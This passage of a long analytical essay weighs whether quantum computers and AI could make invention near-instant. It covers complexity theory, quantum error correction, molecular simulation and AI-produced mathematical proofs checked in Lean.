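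The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP. One example is deciding whether a salesperson can visit every city on a list without travelling more than a given distance. Many tasks in scheduling, layout and design are at least as hard in their general form, so a fast method would matter a great deal for invention.

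BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes. BQP includes all of P. It also includes the yes-or-no version of factoring, which is in NP but which experts do not believe is NP-complete. Most experts expect the NP-complete problems to lie outside BQP. Grover's algorithm reduces a search of 2^n checks to about 2^(n/2), which still grows exponentially.

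This is accepted but not proved, as Aaronson notes in *A complexity theorist's (non)apology*. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues covers only methods that treat the check as a black box, and they stressed that it does not rule out a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. Such an algorithm would have to use the details of the check.

No one has proved in general that quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computation with a polynomial amount of memory, because it can add up the contributions to an amplitude one at a time, though this may take exponentially long. A proof that quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time that ordinary computers cannot would therefore also settle the famous open question of whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory can be solved in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

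More exotic machines do not look more promising. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, reviewed proposals ranging from soap bubbles and protein folding to time travel, and doubted that any would solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### The 2026 proof that large speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm works because its sequence of remainders repeats, which almost no random sequence does. Researchers had long suspected that every very large quantum speed-up depends on some special pattern like this, and Aaronson called the suspicion the "law of conservation of weirdness". If correct, the suspicion would explain why quantum computers threaten some codes but have made so little progress on NP-complete problems.

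In August 2026, *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues) proved a version of the law for algorithms that read their input in a few rounds, making many queries at once in each round. Three months later, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean) removed that restriction.

Turturean's theorem implies that, for any quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question after T queries to its input, an ordinary algorithm can closely estimate the chance of a yes on nearly all inputs. The ordinary algorithm needs a number of queries only polynomial in T.

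The proof uses the fact that the quantum algorithm's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is almost constant, has a variable with a substantial influence on its value. If so, an ordinary algorithm can read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. Turturean proved that, for a polynomial of degree d and variance v, some variable has an influence of at least (v/d)^7. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

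The result concerns growth rates and does not provide a practical way to replace quantum computers. For a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with an error of 0.1 and one input in ten left out, it guarantees only that an ordinary computer needs at most about 7 × 10^34 queries.

The theorem also counts only queries and ignores the work done between them, so it does not show that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP. It applies to yes-or-no questions, and *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same statement is false for problems that ask for a solution. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found one such problem where a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries even though the data are random. That problem was built for the purpose, but it shows that the theorem does not rule out all unexpected quantum speedups.

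This evidence weakens the second premise but does not rule out every version of it. Quantum computers remove some limits for problems with the right structure, but nobody knows how many of the calculations behind useful inventions have that structure.

### Does superintelligence need unlimited computing?

Yampolskiy's hope of avoiding most limits rested partly on hypercomputation, meaning computation that no ordinary computer could perform. The standard model of an ordinary computer is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with unlimited memory that follows a fixed table of instructions. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no such machine can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

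Grabowska and Gunia correctly argue that a quantum computer faces the same barrier. Given enough time, a Turing machine can calculate a quantum computer's amplitudes to any accuracy, so problems that are undecidable for ordinary computers are also undecidable for quantum ones. *On the Theory of Quantum and Towards Practical Computation* (2024) makes the same point.

Several proposed ways around the barrier depend on something infinite. Because amplitudes vary continuously, a single qubit could in theory store a number with infinitely many digits, but Holevo's theorem allows only one bit to be read from it. Other proposals need infinitely precise measurements, or infinitely many steps in a finite time. Grabowska and Gunia, following the logician Martin Davis, reply that such infinities are physically implausible. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a finite region of space can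 hold, and Bremermann's limit, though its derivation is disputed, would similarly limit the speed of computation.

This is a good argument against unlimited computing, and so against any version of the claim that relies on it. But Grabowska and Gunia also conclude that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence through a technological singularity. That follows only if superintelligence requires hypercomputation, which they do not establish. As far as anyone knows, the best human scientists cannot solve Turing's problem either. A system could far surpass them at research without solving it.

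Roger Penrose would object that human understanding already goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes inside neurons. Grabowska and Gunia reject that theory for lack of evidence, noting among other things that brains are probably too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to survive. Without the theory, they have little reason to think that intelligence needs a special kind of computing.

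The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" for the point at which a quantum computer does something that ordinary computers cannot do in practice. Grabowska and Gunia often use it as if it meant hypercomputation, and conclude that it does not appear feasible. But in his 2021 column for Quanta Magazine, Aaronson had already called Google's claim to a speed-up on a contrived test credible. Grabowska and Gunia also write at one point that BQP does not overlap with NP, although factoring belongs to both.

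They do consider whether quantum computers could speed up existing kinds of AI, such as Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. They expect no breakthrough there because exact inference in large networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Requiring exact inference seems too strict, since neither people nor present AI systems need exact answers in the worst case.

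Their point about reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is stronger. Quantum methods have quadratically sped up how such a system chooses its actions, but the system must still wait for its surroundings to respond, and faster computing does not shorten that wait.

Their view of AI is now out of date. Writing in 2024, they described AI as a set of specialised systems without general reasoning, and saw no evidence that it was close to acquiring any. In the summer of 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One of them concerned repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on that subject as a graduate student. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model also produced the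 mathematics for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified.

These systems succeeded on ordinary chips. That undermines Grabowska and Gunia's doubts about AI but supports their narrower claim that superintelligence does not require quantum computers.

By contrast, Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect advanced AI to draw on quantum computers, partly to solve mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary ones. This is plausible for problems with a structure like that of factoring, but solving NP-complete problems this way would require an algorithm that few experts expect to exist.

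A superintelligence might also reduce the need for quantum computers. Several supposed quantum speed-ups have disappeared because someone found an ordinary algorithm that did nearly as well, and AI systems are now good at finding algorithms.

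## What quantum computers could add to research and to AI

A quantum computer can need fewer steps than an ordinary computer and still take longer, because each step is far slower. Most of the delay comes from correcting errors, so the running time depends as much on the machine as on the algorithm.

### Error correction and the machines of late 2026

Heat, vibration and other disturbances change the states of qubits, so a long calculation without error correction almost always goes wrong. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so quantum error correction spreads the state of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether small groups of physical qubits still agree, which reveals errors without revealing the state. A program called a decoder then works out which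 errors probably occurred.

A larger code can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. It helps only if the physical error rate p_phys is below a threshold p_th. The logical error rate is then roughly proportional to

(p_phys/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where d, the code distance, is an odd number that rises with the size of the code. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, raising d from 3 to 5 divides the logical error rate by ten, and raising it from 5 to 7 does so again.

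The record for quantum error correction belongs to Helios, a Quantinuum computer whose qubits are 98 electrically charged atoms. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports storing a logical qubit in 7, then 19, then 37 atoms. Errors fell from about 550 per million rounds of checking to 38 and then 5. The figure of 5 is rough, since it comes from three failures in 29,000 runs, but a twelvefold gain at each step is much larger than the statistical uncertainty. The largest version used 73 of the 98 qubits, including the atoms that carry out the checks. Google's Willow chip made about 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

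Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. Operations on pairs of logical qubits in Helios failed about 70 times per million, and ordinary computers can efficiently simulate operations of this type. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that projection, along with physicist Steven Flammia's comment that it remains to be seen whether errors stay this rare in more complex operations.

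In July, IBM and the University of Chicago ran one of the largest computations with logical qubits so far, using 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits (IBM, 2026). In about 15 minutes, it produced random samples that ordinary computers cannot feasibly produce, but it had no practical purpose. The largest useful quantum computation may be a simulation of protein complexes with up to 12,635 atoms. Infobae's *Qué es Quantum Nighthawk y cómo logra ser la primera computadora cuántica* (2026) reports that the Cleveland Clinic, the Japanese institute RIKEN and IBM drew 1.175 billion samples from a quantum processor for this simulation. Ordinary computers did part of the work, and they routinely simulate proteins of this size by rougher methods, so the number of atoms does not demonstrate a quantum advantage.

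Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, ran increasingly large random calculations on each machine until it stopped completing them reliably. Helios completed calculations of up to 1,504 operations and Willow up to 216, both without error correction. With error-corrected qubits, Helios reached only 40. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take about 250 million such operations, and a standard chemistry problem about 340 million. If machines without error correction kept improving at their past pace, they would reach that scale between 2050 and 2070.

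The companies expect error correction to get them there much sooner. Quantinuum plans a fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, by 2029. IBM plans one, Starling, for the same year, which would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, according to Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*. Its successor, Blue Jay, is supposed to run a billion operations on 2,000 qubits, IBM said in June. The version of the chemistry problem that Proctor and colleagues analysed needs about 1,459 logical qubits and a billion resource-intensive operations, so Starling would be too small for it and Blue Jay about the right size.

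### Why a quadratic speed-up often gains nothing

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Google researchers Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) worked out when a quantum computer's slower steps cancel the gain from needing fewer of them. Quantum computers carry out ordinary logic using the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The researchers estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate on superconducting qubits takes 165 rounds of error checking, or about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does something comparable in well under a nanosecond.

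Suppose a quantum computer solves a problem with M checks that take a time t_Q each, while an ordinary computer needs M² checks that take t_C each. The quantum computer is faster only if M × t_Q is less than M² × t_C, so M has to be larger than t_Q/t_C. The shortest calculation on which it can win therefore takes

t_Q²/t_C

Even a very simple check needs about 100 Toffoli gates, so t_Q is 17 milliseconds, while one ordinary processor core needs about 33 nanoseconds. This gives a break-even time of 2.4 hours. But an ordinary computer can divide this work among many cores, and against 3,000 of them the break-even time rises to about a year. For a more realistic check, from an optimisation method called simulated annealing, the break-even time is 320 days against a single core.

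At these speeds, Grover's algorithm looks much less impressive. It takes 14 minutes to search 2^60 candidates at a million checks a second, but five and a half months at 17 milliseconds a check. That is slower than 3,000 ordinary cores, which finish the same search in about ten weeks.

Faster gates would help a lot, because the break-even time depends on the square of t_Q. Gates ten times faster would cut the year to about four days, but the annealing problem would still take about 26 years to break even against 3,000 cores. A bigger speed-up would help more. If the ordinary computer needed M⁴ checks where the quantum computer needed M, the simple example would break even in about 20 seconds against 3,000 cores.

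Later studies mostly agree. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites exact resource counts for Grover's algorithm that put the crossover far beyond near-term machines, and finds that ordinary hardware still mines Bitcoin faster and more cheaply. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) accepts the pessimistic estimates for modest machines but notes that better error correction could change them. However, *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) rules out any error-correction scheme whose combined overhead in qubits and time stays at a fixed multiple as calculations grow.

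### How a quantum computer simulates a molecule

Simulating molecules and materials is the strongest case for quantum computers, because the speed-up can be much more than quadratic. A molecule's behaviour depends on how its electrons occupy its orbitals, each of which holds up to two. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of orbitals, and the molecule's lowest-energy state is usually a superposition of many of them. An exact calculation on an ordinary computer needs an amplitude for every arrangement, while a quantum computer can hold the same state in two qubits per orbital.

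The standard method, quantum phase estimation, finds the energy of that state.

1. An ordinary computer finds a rough approximation to the lowest-energy state, and the quantum computer prepares it.
2. The quantum computer simulates how the molecule changes over time. A state with a definite energy keeps its form while its amplitude rotates, at a rate proportional to the energy.
3. A second set of qubits records this rotation, and a quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, converts the rate into a number.
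4. A measurement gives the energy. The closer the approximation was to the true state, the better the chance that this is the lowest energy, so a poor start means many repetitions.

Chemists usually want calculated energies to be accurate to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted reaction speed about fivefold.

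The usual test case is FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon that the enzyme nitrogenase uses to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The larger of two standard models has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows more than 10^35 arrangements. In 2021, Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a FeMoco calculation would take just under four days on four million physical qubits. Low and colleagues later reduced the estimate for the larger model to 8.6 hours on 4.5 million qubits, and *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reduced the time by roughly another tenth with better arithmetic.

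Different hardware could reduce the number of qubits far more. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) estimates 7,462 qubits and 3.3 days for the same model. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two main types of error very rare, and the estimate assumes that this error practically never happens. With a less demanding assumption, the requirement for the smaller FeMoco model rises from 6,808 qubits to about 12,100. The researchers work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, but they state these assumptions openly and do not present FeMoco as proof of a quantum advantage.

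### Ordinary computers are catching up

That restraint is justified because in January Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy of the larger model without a quantum computer, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They realised that FeMoco has many competing states but that each is fairly simple, so the hard part is ranking them. They started from 78,750 guesses, discarded most of them using quick calculations and applied two independent, more accurate methods to the best few. The two methods agreed, and the team cautiously estimated the error at 1.25 kilocalories per mole. A leading supercomputer running at its theoretical speed could do the main calculations in about a minute.

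Their answer relies on extrapolation, for which there is no formal theory. Without extrapolation, reaching the same accuracy would take the supercomputer about 23 hours, compared with 8.6 hours on Low and colleagues' hypothetical quantum machine. A quantum computer might therefore still be useful for checking the answer chemists already have for FeMoco. Their advance came from an insight into the problem, and a superintelligence should also be good at finding such insights.

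Cost is another obstacle. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared quantum and ordinary computing on seven difficult models, including catalysts and an enzyme that breaks down drugs. At an optimistic $7,000 an hour for the quantum machine, ordinary computing was cheaper for six of them. For the seventh, FeMoco, the cheaper option depended on which ordinary method was used. The smallest model, a cluster with two iron atoms, took 544 core-hours on ordinary computers, which costs a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices. The quantum machine would take about half an hour and cost more than $3,000. However, Koh and colleagues also found that some published energies for the enzyme were wrong by up to 20 times the usual tolerance, although the calculations had appeared to converge. Ordinary methods exposed these errors, but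 the errors still show why an independent check would be valuable.

Seunghoon Lee and colleagues gave a more general reason for doubt in 2023. Phase estimation rarely finds the right state unless it starts from one that resembles it. But when a simple approximation is close enough to start from, ordinary methods can often improve on it too. *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025) reports that Lee and colleagues concluded that an exponential advantage is unlikely across chemistry as a whole and that polynomial speed-ups are more realistic. FeMoco fits this argument, because Zhai and colleagues found a single simple state with an overlap of about 0.45 with their best calculated state, which makes it a good starting point for quantum and ordinary computers alike.

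One reply is that chemists do not need an exponential advantage. *Quantum Computing Beyond Ground State Electronic Structure* (2025) counts a quantum algorithm as advantageous if it solves problems that are out of reach in practice, even where the running time of ordinary methods grows only polynomially. The running time of CCSD(T), a widely trusted ordinary method, grows as the seventh power of the size of the calculation, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. The running time of phase estimation, a quantum algorithm, is commonly assumed to grow as the third power, so doubling the size multiplies it by 8. Claims of exponential gains also depend on which quantity is used to measure the size of the problem. The gain claimed in *Quantum linear solvers for quantum chemistry* (2026) is exponential in the number of qubits in one register but only polynomial in the number of orbitals.

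These differences suggest which calculations a quantum computer would take over. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that quantum computers will become the better choice for exact calculations in 2031 or 2032 and for CCSD(T) between 2034 and 2036. For density functional theory, which needs less computation and is among the most popular methods in chemistry, the forecast is after 2050 or never. The dates depend on hardware trends, but the order is probably reliable. For some metal-containing molecules, quantum computers may have to be larger than enthusiasts hope before they become the better choice. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (Genin and colleagues, 2025) reports running a quantum algorithm on ordinary processors, where calculations on light-emitting compounds of iridium and platinum stayed manageable up to about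 200 logical qubits.

Lee's argument concerns a quantum system's lowest energy. Quantum computers look more promising for simulating how a system changes over time, because entanglement between its parts tends to grow and methods on ordinary computers then need more and more memory. IBM reports that simulating the current version of an experiment it ran with the company Algorithmiq on a model material would take the leading ordinary methods about 240 times as much memory as simulating an earlier version. With Oak Ridge National Laboratory, IBM also simulated real magnetic materials and got results consistent with neutron-scattering experiments.

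### Quantum machine learning

Researchers hope quantum computers could train better AI models. Much of machine learning is linear algebra, and a quantum algorithm from 2009 solves some systems of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. But reading in N arbitrary input numbers takes about N steps, and so does reading out N answers. The algorithm keeps its speed advantage only if a short rule generates the input numbers and the user wants a brief summary of the solution.

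A future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each taking in one bit every 10 microseconds, could read a billion bits a second. At that rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, would take nearly two days to load. Because measurement destroys the loaded state, a thousand runs would require loading the data a thousand times, which would take about five years.

Some claimed quantum speed-ups turned out not to need a quantum computer. One quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. It assumed that the data was stored so that a computer could quickly pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with the same access could recommend products almost as well by sampling a small part of the data, and that the number of steps also grew only slowly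 with the amount of data. Similar algorithms followed for other tasks in which a few patterns explain most of the data. They do not work where such patterns are missing, so quantum computers may still be faster at some of those tasks.

Results are more convincing when the data are already quantum. In 2025, a team led by the Technical University of Denmark used entangled light to learn the noise pattern of an optical system in about 15 minutes. The team estimated that the same task would take 20 million years without entanglement. The method could be very useful for testing quantum devices, but text and images are not quantum data. In November 2026, the energy company E.ON reported a 15-fold speed-up over IBM's previous quantum chip in quantum machine learning for power grids. This result does not show an advantage over ordinary computers.

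### Does AI close the loop?

Quantum Zeitgeist's proposed loop begins with AI improving quantum computers, and this is already happening. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, for example, finds ways to run calculations with fewer of the gates that need the most resources under error correction. Quantinuum has trained neural-network decoders that are fast enough to keep up with Helios, but they are not yet essential. In the tests with 19 atoms per logical qubit, the two neural networks left 29 and 37 errors uncorrected, while a conventional decoder that is also fast enough left 18. The record error rate came from a slower conventional decoder.

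Some of these improvements could take effect quickly. Quantinuum (2026) cut its own record error rate tenfold within about a month by using a different code on the same hardware, though the new code used up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 10 for the old one. New processors take much longer, as the plans for 2029 suggest. Even cooling is slow by the standards of the practical reading. A system that IBM made by joining two refrigeration modules took almost five days to reach its operating temperature.

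The loop breaks at the step from quantum computers back to AI. No leading AI model got its abilities from a quantum computer. Quantum computers could most plausibly contribute training data for chemistry. Zhai and colleagues suggest combining accurate calculations with machine learning to study how nitrogenase works, and a quantum computer could supply some of those calculations. But each FeMoco energy would take 8.6 hours to calculate, so one machine would produce only about a thousand a year. Such data would make AI better at chemistry, with no obvious benefit to its ability to do AI research or design quantum computers, which the loop would need to sustain itself.

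### How much work a perfect simulator would remove

Even if a quantum computer could calculate any property of any molecule or material instantly and for free, the gain would depend on what share of a project's time this saved.

| Share of time removed | Speed-up | Length of a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 9 years |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 6 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99.97% | about 3,650 times | 1 day |

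Nobody seems to have measured this share, so any figure is a guess. Of ten years spent developing a new industrial catalyst, perhaps one goes to calculations and three to laboratory tests done only to find out which candidate works. A perfect simulator could remove those four years, or 40 per cent of the total. The other six would go into making the catalyst in quantity and proving it in a working plant. For a new drug, 10 to 20 per cent seems more likely, since testing in animals and people takes most of the time. On these guesses, the simulator would be well worth having but would fall far short of the tenfold speed-up in the modest reading.

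Even the 40 per cent figure depends on researchers knowing which candidates to simulate. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60. To find a single right molecule among them, Grover's algorithm would need nearly 10^30 simulations, which would take about 25 trillion years at a billion simulations a second.

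## Discovery that needs only reasoning and computing

The third premise, that invention requires only thought and computation, is closest to true in mathematics, algorithm design and parts of cryptography. Results in these fields are arguments, programs or numbers, which can be checked without building or growing anything. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled famous problems in these fields, some within the hours or days allowed by the practical reading of "instantaneous".

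### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each.

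OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how a system of AI agents found that it can. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Some groups were asked to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents also solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, using the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction).

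Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. In it, a smooth outside force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex, which gets thinner as its speed grows without limit, while its energy stays finite. Translating the proof into code that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

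If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done a century of continuous work in total. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. Navier–Stokes accounts for a little over two-fifths of that. The run does not show how much longer 1,000 agents would have needed. Trammell's proposed test of larger and larger groups would measure that.

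In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a readable proof that the same is true for the Euler equations. They used AI heavily for both. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the Navier–Stokes method. A computer constructs an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Both results have machine-checkable versions.

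### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood ones, lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from the usual estimate.

*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to solve the problem. Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics he had not fully mastered. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof and got only a related result, so the successful attempt came about three months after the failed one.

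Six weeks is too slow to meet the practical reading of "instantaneous", but some consequences were immediate. As Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* points out, mathematicians had already published many theorems that depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true. Those that needed only the versions Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally.

The Yang–Mills problem took longer to settle, though not because the AI was slow. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of this Millennium problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically well defined, and the second half, the "mass gap", is to prove that it predicts no massless particles. An unreleased OpenAI model had a written proof of the first half on 9 September, according to an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The machine-checkable version was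 ready on 16 October, and OpenAI announced the result ten days later.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. All of those two months came after the model had found its argument, so finding it instantly would not have shortened them.

### Algorithms and codes

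An algorithm is an invention as well as a discovery, because anyone with a computer can use it as soon as it exists. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the network's size, and the method uses no randomness. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades.

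In the November blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The practical gain may be small, since a method that does make random choices has achieved the same average speed since 1995.

OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was that one standard NP-complete problem needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Disproving it does not settle whether P equals NP, because the fastest method could still need more than polynomial time.

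The quickest case comes from cryptography. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve codes, which protect online communication, rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human searchers trying to find the seeds' origin had been following an agency employee's recollection of a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. This origin makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible.

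The right idea, to search starting times instead of seeds, made the search far smaller. A 160-bit seed has about 10^48 possible values, but a year has only about 32 million seconds. If the clock counted seconds, a computer could try every starting time in a decade almost instantly and compare the output with the published seeds. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

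None of these results is known to have needed a quantum computer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, Alpöge worked with a version of Claude, and the programs that checked the proofs ran on ordinary processors.

### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the proofs above are written in Lean, a programming language that treats a mathematical statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that every function receives the right type of input, back to the axioms. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that this suits AI because mathematicians have to trust only the kernel, however a model wrote the proof.

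Kernels can have bugs too, so programmers have written several in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of several independent checkers. Once the code had compiled, the fastest checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Finding the proof took six weeks, roughly 20,000 times as long.

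A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Checking the statement was easy because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Yang–Mills theory was harder because someone had to judge whether a million lines of code captured what physicists mean by the theory. No kernel can make that judgment, so the five physicists spent much of their effort on it.

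Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was a serious bottleneck. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished the job in 11 days, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. If five years was a fair estimate, that is a speed-up of about 165 times, far more than the modest reading requires.

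The formal proof is much longer than the human one, though. Mathematicians call the ratio of their lengths the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity, 2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* gives the lengths as 13 million lines of code and 129 printed pages, or about 100,000 lines a page. Much of that code proves earlier results that the human proof could simply cite.

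Quick, reliable checking may matter well beyond mathematics. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including better AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky's condition also leaves out how long the test takes. A Lean check takes minutes, but an equally definite test of whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes years.

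### Borrowed ideas and open problems

The four-day figure for Navier–Stokes excludes the years of human work that the proof drew on. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way of building flows that blow up. Tao (2026) describes their approach as adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, and then the next one follows.

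The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents mainly followed this work. Alpöge and Buckmaster also mainly followed it. Their progress prompted the rumours that led OpenAI to start, and they have questioned whether OpenAI used their ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

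The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. This supports the case for fast discovery as much as it weakens it, because AI can supply the missing labor if a problem stays open only because too few people can do the work.

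Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". Such guesses have often been wrong. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. But Witten does give a specific reason for his guess, and the mass gap was still open in late November.

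It is unclear whether AI can do without such groundwork. In September, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid saw no sign yet of AI making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis was that it worked quite differently. If he is right, Abouzaid's observation may already be out of date.

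### Choosing the question and judging the answer

People chose the problems in most of these cases, and the choice affected the speed of discovery. OpenAI's staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result. They could pick from a list of famous, precisely stated problems, and most research has no such list.

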